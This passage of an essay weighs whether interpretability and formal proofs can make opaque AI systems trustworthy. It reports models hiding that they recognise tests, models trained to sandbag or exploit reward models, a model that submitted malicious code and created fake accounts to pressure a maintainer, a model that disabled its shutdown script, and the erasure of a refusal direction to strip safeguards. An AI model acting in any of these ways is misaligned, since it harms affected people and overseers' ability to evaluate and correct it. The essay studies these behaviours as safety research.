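The sizes of the parts make this plausible. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, but they have to pass information through a residual stream that holds only 4,096 numbers for each word, so the stream needs compression far more than the neurons do. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worthwhile. As further evidence, she cites Goodfire's parameter decomposition, which found fewer active pieces in the neuron layers than there are neurons.

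If she is right, Cammarata can be correct about neurons while the connections between them remain hard to read. The accidental connections that Turner and colleagues study arise in the residual stream, so they would exist even if every neuron had a perfectly clear function.

### How 90% and 0.01% can both be right

Several prominent researchers were unimpressed by Cammarata's essay. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't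 think it significantly changed the big picture. His team had already moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's differ by a factor of 9,000, but they measure different things. Cammarata counts the neurons whose function someone can name. Hilton's figure concerns how the model works, and naming a neuron's function does not explain the computation it is part of.

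In the network that adds hours on a 113-hour clock, simple formulas describe 433 of the 512 neurons, and each of these neurons follows one of a few frequencies. A researcher could label this 85% of the neurons correctly, with notes such as "frequency 14", and still not know that the network was doing addition. To explain the computation, Nanda and colleagues also had to work out how these neurons combine to produce the sum.

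Nobody can do this for a large language model. Labels like "Colorado" or "says John" suggest when a neuron matters, but they don't show how hundreds of thousands of neurons together determine whether the model deletes a file. Researchers also haven't shown what happens to the missing quarter in Goodfire's substitution test when many neurons act in sequence. The errors might cancel, as they do in the clock network, or they might build up.

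Hilton's 0.01% isn't a measurement either, since researchers have no agreed unit of understanding. It is better read as "almost none", which is fair if understanding a network means being able to replace its computation with an explanation. Cammarata's result matters because it could make it much easier to start looking for such an explanation. If the neurons are readable, researchers can study the network itself instead of an imperfect copy.

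The labels also depend on the texts that people use to find them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one original aim of this research was to anticipate problems in situations outside the training data. But a neuron's label comes from situations that somebody has already tried. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott give an example in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a certain neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google. When they used a different collection of texts, the pattern disappeared and the neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentence. Tigges and colleagues also trace what later neurons do with a neuron's output, which probably reduces this risk, but their traces still start from particular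 texts.

### Whether a short explanation can be faithful

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the difficulty is permanent. They argue that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind fits in under a kilobyte, about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago. A summary also has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

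Arithmetic supports part of this. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are at most 2^8,000 explanations of that length. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so there are vastly more possible networks than explanations, and most networks can't have a short explanation of their own that captures every detail. But this counts all possible files, and nearly all of those are random numbers. Trained networks are much more regular, and people seldom want every detail. The clock network has more than 200,000 parameters, yet a paragraph and a formula give its answer to all 12,769 questions.

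Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly reply that addition has a simple rule, unlike recognising pedestrians. If so, the complexity of the task limits the explanation, not the size of the network. A language model stores millions of facts, too many to fit in a paragraph, and the same would be true of a readable program that stored those facts.

A long explanation can still be useful, because people can read only the parts they need. Nobody keeps all of the Linux operating system's tens of millions of lines of code in mind, but programmers find and fix its faults by reading the relevant parts. Someone who wants to know why a hospital's network rates patients with asthma as low risk needs to trace how it handles asthma, and can ignore how it handles broken legs. Beckmann and colleagues traced most of the taxi network's illegal turns to overlapping patterns for intersections, without explaining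 everything else the network does.

This reply works only if researchers can tell which parts of a network matter. In ordinary software, programmers can often show that one part can't affect another. In a neural network, nearly everything connects to nearly everything else, mostly weakly. In Goodfire's test, the weakest activations mattered little on average, but small contributions can add up when they push the same way, as with the 10,000 tiny pixel changes that can fool an image classifier. A partial explanation can therefore hold for ordinary inputs and fail for unusual ones. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that handle multiple-choice questions. Those parts explained the model's answers less well when the question format changed slightly.

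How much understanding people need also depends on what they want to know. Researchers can show that a network sometimes relies on the wrong thing by finding just one circuit and testing it by changing the activations. Showing that no input will ever make the network do something harmful requires them to account for every part that could contribute, including the weak connections. The compression argument is a reason to think that anyone is unlikely to do this by reading a large model and keeping all of it in mind, but it doesn't imply that a particular failure must remain unexplained.

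## Whether reading a network helps to correct it

Pearl complained that when deep learning fails, its users don't know what went wrong or what to fix. He wrote this before anyone had extracted features from a large language model, so the complaint may be out of date. It also covers two separate problems, since people can find the cause of a fault or remove the fault without doing the other. Reading a network is only worth the effort if it works better than easier methods, such as observing the network's behavior and retraining it.

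### Models that suspect a test

People learn little from watching a model if it behaves differently when it thinks it is being watched. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. A model can consider this without believing it, and one that believes it may still behave as usual. But a good result is then ambiguous, since the model may be behaving well only because it thinks it is being tested.

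Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and examiners read it for signs of evaluation awareness, but they can miss a lot this way. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 72% and 11% for its predecessor.

Newer models also need to write down less of their working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), AISI found that, without any written working, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition mathematics student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes.

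When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests. But researchers realised that it was recognising the tests, a problem known as evaluation awareness. They responded by changing its activations with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they add to or subtract from the activations.

Suppose that two activations are 5 and 1 on a prompt that looks like a test, and 2 and 1 on a similar prompt that looks like real use. The difference, 3 and 0, is a rough vector for "this is a test". If the activations on a new prompt are 4 and 7, subtracting the vector leaves 1 and 7. Real vectors have thousands of entries. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the post in which Google DeepMind's team explained its change of strategy, reports that the best vector for Sonnet 4.5 nevertheless came from a single pair of prompts. With that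 vector subtracted, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

This is probably the best example so far of using internal access to correct a misleading test of a leading model. The true rate could be higher than 8%, because the vector only partly suppressed the model's awareness, or lower, because changing the model this way may itself have caused some of the misbehaviour. DeepMind's researchers regard ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty. One check is to see whether random changes of the same size have the same effect.

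A similar question divides Anthropic and AISI. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in their tests after a security incident in July 2026. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. Both explanations predict the same outputs in the test but different ones outside it. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access for this reason. Without it, governments may soon be unable to verify developers' claims about the safety of their models.

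### Looking for a planted goal

Researchers who deliberately train a fault into a model can check whether a diagnosis is correct, because they know what the fault is. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to get high scores by exploiting flaws in reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. The researchers made up these flaws, and the model learned about them from documents in its training data. One document might say that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The model then added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

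Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing its objective. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its replies, and failed to find the objective. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to expose the objective.

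The game shows that access of some kind helps a great deal, which is encouraging for white-box methods. It doesn't show how much of the help came from the network's internals, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights. The data contained documents that described the flaws in plain English, so a team with access to it could find most of the answer by searching for them.

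In later contests, white-box methods did less well. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from AISI and its collaborators, studies models that deliberately underperform to hide what they can do. One team prepared five models, some of which did this, and a second team could not reliably tell which. Of the ten detection methods AISI evaluated in the game, those that used only the models' outputs failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Probes on the models' activations looked more promising but weren't reliable either.

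Training the underperforming models on a single correct demonstration of the task did restore their full ability. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so it isn't a good way to detect which models are hiding their ability. But an evaluator who mainly wants to know how capable a model is could train it this way without needing to find out whether it had been hiding its ability.

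AuditBench, a benchmark from early 2026, has 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it when asked. An AI agent audits them with different sets of tools. White-box tools helped the agent in some cases, but it did best with tools that had another model write a wide range of prompts for the audited model. Some tools produced good evidence on their own but didn't help the agent much, because it failed to use that evidence.

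In these contests, someone had planted the fault, usually in one concentrated burst of training. A fault that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse, and nobody can tell the auditors afterwards whether they found it. Jordan Taylor, who works at AISI, wrote in May 2026, as a personal view, that auditors can usually find planted goals that a model is aware of, using white-box techniques among others. Taylor added that researchers may be playing on "easy-mode" compared with what is coming.

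### Explaining incidents that nobody planned

The incidents of 2026, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises, were a harder test. Anthropic at first mostly blamed the exercises, calling the events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" in a July statement quoted by Forkast. (The harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools.) The statement was fair about the mistaken internet connection.

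Anthropic published a fuller diagnosis in September. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* explains that it drew on analysis of the models' activations and on resampling, in which researchers rerun a model from some point in the record to see how often it does the same thing. The models turned out to be at fault as well as the set-up, because their reasoning was biased towards interpreting evidence in favour of carrying on with the task.

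Investigators found the incidents by reading outputs, and only then used white-box evidence to examine them more closely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude read those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

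Extra training reduces the biased reasoning, but Anthropic still doesn't know exactly what produces it, according to The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident*. Identifying and reducing the fault is better than having no clue, as Pearl put it, but the company can't be sure that the training has addressed the cause, or where else the same fault might show up.

Two groups investigated the July incident at AISI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of a security exercise, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm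 resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, AISI's own investigators, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), worked from the model's behaviour and written reasoning. They rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and reran it. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar behaviour in models from other companies.

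Investigators reached this substantial diagnosis without having to read the network. Written reasoning alone would have been weak evidence, because investigators who had read only the transcript might have concluded that the model had made an honest mistake about who was real. But the questions don't establish what the model took to be true during the attack. It might have stopped representing the harm, or represented it and attacked anyway. Researchers could look for evidence of either in its activations, then change those activations to see whether the attack stops.

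Reading a model's written reasoning is sometimes enough to correct its behaviour. DeepMind's researchers used this method to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down. While solving a series of mathematics problems, the model learned that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown before it had finished. It had access to the shutdown script and sometimes disabled it, which looked like self-preservation. From its reasoning, the researchers suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. This worked because the written reasoning accurately reflected what the model was doing.

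### Repairs from the inside

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and other colleagues (2024) almost completely repaired a small system. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. The classifier learned to rely largely on gender, so it was right only about 62% of the time on a balanced set of biographies. The researchers examined the features it used and removed those they judged unrelated to profession. Accuracy rose to about 88%, and to about 93% after some retraining. A classifier trained on balanced biographies from the start did no better.

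The doctors in Lipton's example could do the same with the entry for asthma in a readable model. The researchers saw that the classifier was using the wrong evidence, and they could fix it without collecting any biographies of female professors. However, the underlying language model had only 70 million parameters, and a person would recognise the fault as soon as they saw the features.

Researchers have also corrected errors in larger models by steering. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied multiple-choice questions on which Claude 3.5 Haiku's tendency to avoid harmful subjects interfered with its answers. They raised its accuracy from 48.1% to 93% by steering a single feature associated with refusal, so the model evidently already had the knowledge to answer.

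But steering a feature usually affects more than the fault. When researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere strengthened a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small language model, the model resisted more attempts to extract harmful answers but did worse on ordinary questions. People can also use knowledge of a network's internals to remove a safeguard. In a 2024 study of 13 chat models, Arditi and colleagues found that each model's refusals depended largely on a single direction in its activations, and that erasing this direction made the models comply with harmful requests.

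Knowing where a network stores something doesn't necessarily show where to change it. For many facts, Hase and colleagues (2023) measured which layer of a language model seemed to hold the fact and which layer was best to edit to replace it. The first barely predicted the second, and researchers could often change a fact by editing a layer that didn't seem to hold it.

### Changing what a model learns

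It may be better to prevent a fault than to suppress it every time the model runs. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues found directions in language models' activations for traits such as malice, flattery and making things up. When they trained the models further on various data, how far the activations moved along a direction correlated strongly (0.76 to 0.97) with how much of that trait the models then showed.

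This lets developers screen training data before using it. If the answers in a batch of examples lie further along the flattery direction than the model's own answers would, training on the batch will probably make the model more prone to flattery. The method caught some harmful examples that another language model had read and approved. It identifies data by its effect on the network, which isn't always obvious from the text.

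The researchers also compared steering a model after training with steering it during training. Subtracting a trait's vector from a finished model reduced the trait but also lowered the model's scores on a test of general knowledge. Adding the vector during training worked better and did much less damage to general knowledge. The bad data normally push the weights towards the trait, but when the vector already supplies the trait, the data push them less. The researchers then remove the vector once training ends.

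Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) went further by erasing concepts throughout training. Training a model to write insecure computer code can also make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. To prevent this, they looked for directions in the activations that seemed to represent the unwanted concepts and erased them, so that the model had to learn its task without them. It gave about a tenth as many malicious answers and did no worse at the task. They didn't need to change the training data or collect examples of good behaviour. But a person or a program still has to recognise which directions are unwanted, and the method can't remove a concept that nobody has found.

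When people reward a model for what a detector finds in its activations, the training can also make the detector's output less informative.

### When a simple probe does better

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then tried them on a practical task, detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. The researchers expected a detector built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar prompts than a linear probe, which uses all the activations and provides no explanation.

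The reverse happened. The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt it hadn't trained on. Detectors built from about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders on more conversations closed only about half the gap. The team got similarly poor results using autoencoders to make models forget things. Autoencoder features also did not beat the vector from a single pair of prompts in the Sonnet 4.5 tests.

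The detector cannot use any information that the autoencoder's copy of the activations loses. But to build the probe, someone had to know what to look for and collect examples of it. A probe for harmful requests will not reveal that a model is planning a rhyme or seeking high scores from its graders. The DeepMind team still considers autoencoders a powerful way to discover things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's internal signals for whether it can recall facts about a person. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team thinks building a data set for that purpose usually works better.

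The comparison also shows that white-box evidence can be useful without making a network much easier to understand. A linear probe counts as white-box evidence because it reads activations, and it can reliably detect a problem while explaining little about how the network works.

### Why two laboratories changed direction

Developers can put filters on a model, but they discover each way around them only by trying. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that if the original programme let developers look inside the model, they "might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks", meaning prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, and to find out what dangerous knowledge it has. That would require a nearly complete account of the network.

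In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. It was disappointed by its own progress and that of others. The errors in autoencoders' copies showed no sign of going away. Models had begun to carry out long chains of actions with outside tools, which made their computations much more complicated. Also, when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may partly compensate, so the experiment understates what the disabled part normally does.

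The team's second reason was about how it judged its own work. For months it had measured progress by how accurately autoencoders copied activations, but nobody could say how much accuracy was enough or what a better score would let them do. It now starts from a task with a checkable result, such as finding a planted goal, and first tries the methods that take the least work. Its favourite example is the Sonnet 4.5 episode, in which researchers with a very incomplete understanding of the model still fixed a test that had stopped working.

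Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change over the following year. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team once aimed mainly to break models down into understandable parts and describe how those parts interact. It now favours work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring activations for misconduct that the models don't mention in their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that the need for such work has grown, since Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and investigations of incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

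Anthropic's reasons are therefore less of an admission of failure than DeepMind's. Anthropic's team moved partly because other people needed its tools, which doesn't mean it gave up on its earlier research. DeepMind's team did lower its expectations, but it doesn't claim that complete reverse-engineering is impossible or that everyone should stop pursuing it. It calls the ambitious programme one bet among several and says it can't rule out success with more time and investment.

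Some researchers think the change is a mistake. A commenter on the DeepMind post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have explained in advance what their theories would be good for, or would have got far if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. The team replied that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but that too many already do. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects that when tools put a model's internal activity into words, they may describe thoughts the model never had. He wants researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving a measured result. Cammarata thinks the outlook for understanding whole networks is far better than he had feared, because he believes their neurons are readable after all.

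Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, now hopes to combine partial understanding with other methods. The podcaster Rob Wiblin summarises this as the view that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people cope. Taken literally, those figures mean missing about 19% of what the model represents. That level of understanding may be enough to investigate an incident, but it falls short of Amodei's hope of blocking every jailbreak.

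## Checking and proving results without understanding the network

Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can check in a minute that 89 × 97 = 8,633. The check works the same way whether the factors came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a network that nobody understands. For tasks like this, people can rely on an opaque system's answers without explaining how it works. Sometimes they can also prove facts about the network itself.

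### A theorem whose proof nobody had understood

In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture found by an internal model. The conjecture says, roughly, that for certain systems of equations it is extremely hard to find even a bad solution when a nearly perfect one exists. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported the next day that the proof came with a version in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, but that apparently no human had understood it yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, told him that it read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". She spent most of October working it out with other experts and an AI model. While the network and its proof were both still opaque, the Lean version gave mathematicians good reason to believe the theorem.

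A Lean proof consists of small steps, each applying a fixed rule to axioms, definitions or earlier results. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. A model's mistakes therefore waste time but don't end up in the accepted results. If a model wrote a correct proof only one time in ten, ten independent attempts would produce at least one correct proof 65% of the time, and the kernel would reject the incorrect ones.

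OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 open problems and produced 372 results, only some of which have Lean proofs. OpenAI retracted a partial result on another famous problem, the Hodge conjecture, because of a sign error. Lean's kernel would catch such an error in a formal proof.

A successful check means little if the proof has gaps. Lean lets people mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry" and add axioms, which could even include the theorem they want to prove. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* therefore specifies that Claude's proof contains no "sorry" and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

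The checking software could also have a bug. A commenter on the blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) had heard from better-informed people that such bugs seem to matter only in examples designed to exploit them. Another replied that a swarm of AI agents might well find a way to exploit one. This worry is reasonable for models that cheat at programming tasks, but people can reduce the risk by running the proof through a second, independently written checker.

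### Whether the theorem is the right one

The kernel guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement matches what people meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A correct formal statement is that for every number n, there is a prime p larger than n such that p + 2 is also prime. If the person leaves out "larger than n", the primes 3 and 5 are enough to prove the statement, and Lean will accept the proof. Naskręcki (2026) warns in *VIASM Mini-Course · Hanoi 2026 · Lecture 6* that a green checkmark "can still certify the wrong theorem".

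People still do this part of the work, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The article reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations for fluid flow can "blow up", and that another model translated the proof into Lean in 17 hours.

Later in October, models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how long computers need to solve certain logic puzzles. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider compared OpenAI's Lean statement with the announced result. He found that it correctly states the refutation, though for a somewhat slower method than the one in the paper. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out that AI models compared Anthropic's Lean proof with the printed one. Lean's kernel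 does not check such comparisons, but a person can make them without reading the whole proof, since only the statement and the definitions it uses have to be right.

### Software that comes with a proof

Language models can also write proofs about programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many random inputs to check for crashes. The researchers turned these tests into formal statements about every input of up to 64 megabytes.

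The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. The Russian news site OpenNET (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. A program called Rocq checks the proofs, so nobody has to read them. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed, including one in the XML-parsing library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

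The fourth premise of the five-step argument is that a network matches the intended behaviour only where training tested it. Here an opaque network produced results that hold for inputs nobody has tried, so the premise isn't true of Claude's checked output, though it may still be true of Claude itself.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries and apply to a mathematical model of one kind of processor, RISC-V, running Linux. They establish only that a program will exit normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own built-in checks, not that the libraries work correctly in every respect.

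Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the term "logic bugs" for errors in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work, such as a shop's program applying a discount twice. Automated tools seldom detect these bugs because nothing visibly fails.

Ruling out logic bugs requires a written specification of what the program should do. For zlib, the compression code in the Linux kernel, engineers published a standard decades ago, and Claude proved that the code follows it. Most software has no such document, and it is easy to make mistakes when writing one. For example, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the rule that a sorting program must return a list in ascending order. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is writing the specification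 and choosing the assumptions.

Better tools can remove some of these assumptions. In October 2026 the security company Zellic announced a proof that covers everything a complete Linux program does on x86, a far more common kind of processor that is also harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) explains that working directly on machine code also removes the need to trust the compiler that produced it. *The Specification Spectrum* notes that verified code still has to exchange data with unverified databases and other unverified software.

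### Tasks without a checker

Hillel Wayne teaches TLA+, a language for describing and checking the designs of complicated systems. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026) writes that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". Wayne was replying to enthusiasts who claimed in September 2026 that such methods would permanently solve the problems of AI-written software. It is easy to state in TLA+ that at most one traffic light at a junction is ever green, but nobody knows how to state in any formal language that a chatbot's advice is helpful.

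Fairness can be defined formally in several ways that conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 loan applicants from one town would repay, and 30 of 100 from another. A program that lends to exactly those 90 people treats everyone who would repay alike, but approves twice as many people from the first town. If it approved equal numbers from both, it would have to refuse some people who would repay or lend to some who wouldn't. A proof could establish that the program meets one of these standards, but not which standard is fair.

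Honesty can also be checked only partly by a program. A program can check that a quotation appears word for word in its source, but not whether it misleads readers about what the author thought. Companies often use a second language model to evaluate this. It can catch many errors, but it is also opaque and makes mistakes, so its approval is evidence of honesty but does not prove it.

Many jobs can be partly checked. A model that writes accounting software can supply a proof that the totals always add up, but what to show the customer is a matter of judgement. Checking therefore works best when people can separate out the part of a job that has a precise specification. It does not narrow the gap between that specification and what they intend.

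### Proving what a network can output

For some networks, researchers can prove facts about the outputs for a whole range of inputs at once. They usually start by working out the lowest and highest values each neuron can take.

Suppose a network has one input x, from 0 to 1, and two neurons, each of which outputs zero when its sum is negative. Neuron A computes x, neuron B computes x − 0.5, and the network outputs A − B. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 0.6.

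Neuron A lies between 0 and 1, and neuron B between 0 and 0.5, so the output lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the calculation treats the neurons as independent. The output could reach 1 only if x were 1 for neuron A and at most 0.5 for neuron B.

Splitting the problem into two cases gives an exact answer:

- If x is at most 0.5, neuron B is zero and the output is x, which is at most 0.5.
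- If x is above 0.5, the output is x − (x − 0.5), which is always 0.5.

The output therefore never exceeds 0.5, and this holds for infinitely many inputs, of which we tested none.

Each neuron that might switch on or off within the range can double the number of cases. 300 such neurons could produce about 10^90 cases, too many to check one by one. Verification tools avoid most of them because many neurons stay on or stay off throughout the range, and because sloping lines often bound a neuron's value well enough that the tool doesn't have to check its on and off cases separately.

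In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified networks of 300 neurons designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that one network always advises a sharp right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. By 2025 the best tools could handle image classifiers with millions of weights, though each proof typically covers only slight changes to one picture. Chatbots have many thousands of times as many weights as these classifiers.

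Another method, randomized smoothing, needs no access to the network's insides. It gives the network many copies of a picture with random noise added and takes the most common answer. If that answer leads by a wide enough margin, we can statistically guarantee that no sufficiently small change to the picture would change that most common answer. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues used this method to certify the correct label for 49% of the pictures in a standard test, with a small, known chance of error for each.

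The changes they allowed were tiny. The largest, spread evenly over a picture, would alter each colour value by about a third of a step on a 256-step scale. The choice of what to prove is also a compromise. People want the network to recognise a panda in any photograph, but nobody can define the set of all panda photographs, so researchers prove something about pictures almost identical to one photograph.

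### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Understanding the network can greatly reduce the computation a proof needs, though none of these methods requires it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers that output the largest number in a list.

If the list has four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible lists. The simplest way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on all of them. With ten numbers, there are about 10^18 lists, which is too many to run.

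Such a network works mainly by giving larger numbers more attention and copying the number that gets the most. Someone who knows this can study combinations of three numbers: the largest, a competitor, and the last number on the list, where the network makes its comparison. There are at most 262,144 of these combinations, however long the list is. The proof assumes the worst case for everything else on the list, so it guarantees a minimum accuracy, which may be lower than the true one.

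Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of such proofs and applied them to 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and more faithful explanations gave minimums closer to the true accuracy. These results suggest a way to grade explanations without asking whether a researcher finds them satisfying. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a verifying program that takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a worst-case limit on performance. The limit holds even if the explanation is wrong, though it may then be too low to be useful.

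The main obstacle to a proof is the part of the computation that no explanation covers. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.5, and a thousand unexplained contributions could each change the scores by up to 0.001. They may well cancel, as random changes to an image's pixels mostly do, but a proof has to allow for them all acting in the same direction, which would add up to 1, more than the lead.

Gross and colleagues call these remainders structureless errors and found that they compound from one part of the network to the next. They suggest that researchers may have to settle for arguments about the typical case. Their networks had a single attention layer and no ordinary neurons. In a large language model, even good descriptions of single neurons miss about a quarter of what the neurons do, so the remainders would be very large.

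### Guaranteed safe AI

Instead of proving things about a network, engineers can try to prove that whatever the network does, the result will be safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a programme for this with three components:

- A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
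- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it won't.

An opaque network might steer a delivery robot. In the world model, the robot needs at most 2 seconds and 3 metres to stop, and people walk at up to 2 metres a second. The gap between the robot and a person can therefore shrink by at most 3 + 4 = 7 metres while the robot is stopping. A short, readable program overrides the network and brakes whenever anybody comes within 8 metres. If the world model is right, the robot will never drive into anyone, whatever the network decides.

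Critics object that the world model and the specification are approximations too, so the programme only moves the problem to them. If someone runs towards the robot at 5 metres a second, the gap could shrink by 13 metres. The specification also doesn't mention ladders, so the robot could knock one over and injure the person on it from well over 8 metres away.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, writing that the world model need not be complete and that where feasible it should exaggerate the possible effects. Most people walk more slowly than the assumed 2 metres a second, and the robot usually stops sooner than in the model, but these errors only make it brake too early. An approximation known to err on the safe side can support a good guarantee. Raising the assumed speed to 12 metres a second, faster than any sprinter averages over 100 metres, would make the guarantee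 cover the runner, but the robot would then hardly move in a crowd.

The objection is much stronger when nobody knows which side is safe. A chatbot acts by producing sentences, and their effects depend on what readers believe and do. No one has a model that puts useful limits on those effects, and a limit broad enough to be certain would probably forbid the chatbot from saying anything. The programme is therefore more promising for robots, power grids and software than for general conversation.

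### What complexity theory rules out

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that network verification is NP-hard, so the doubling of cases is not just a weakness of present tools. A method that always solved the problem quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a quick method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but this question, known as P versus NP, is still open.

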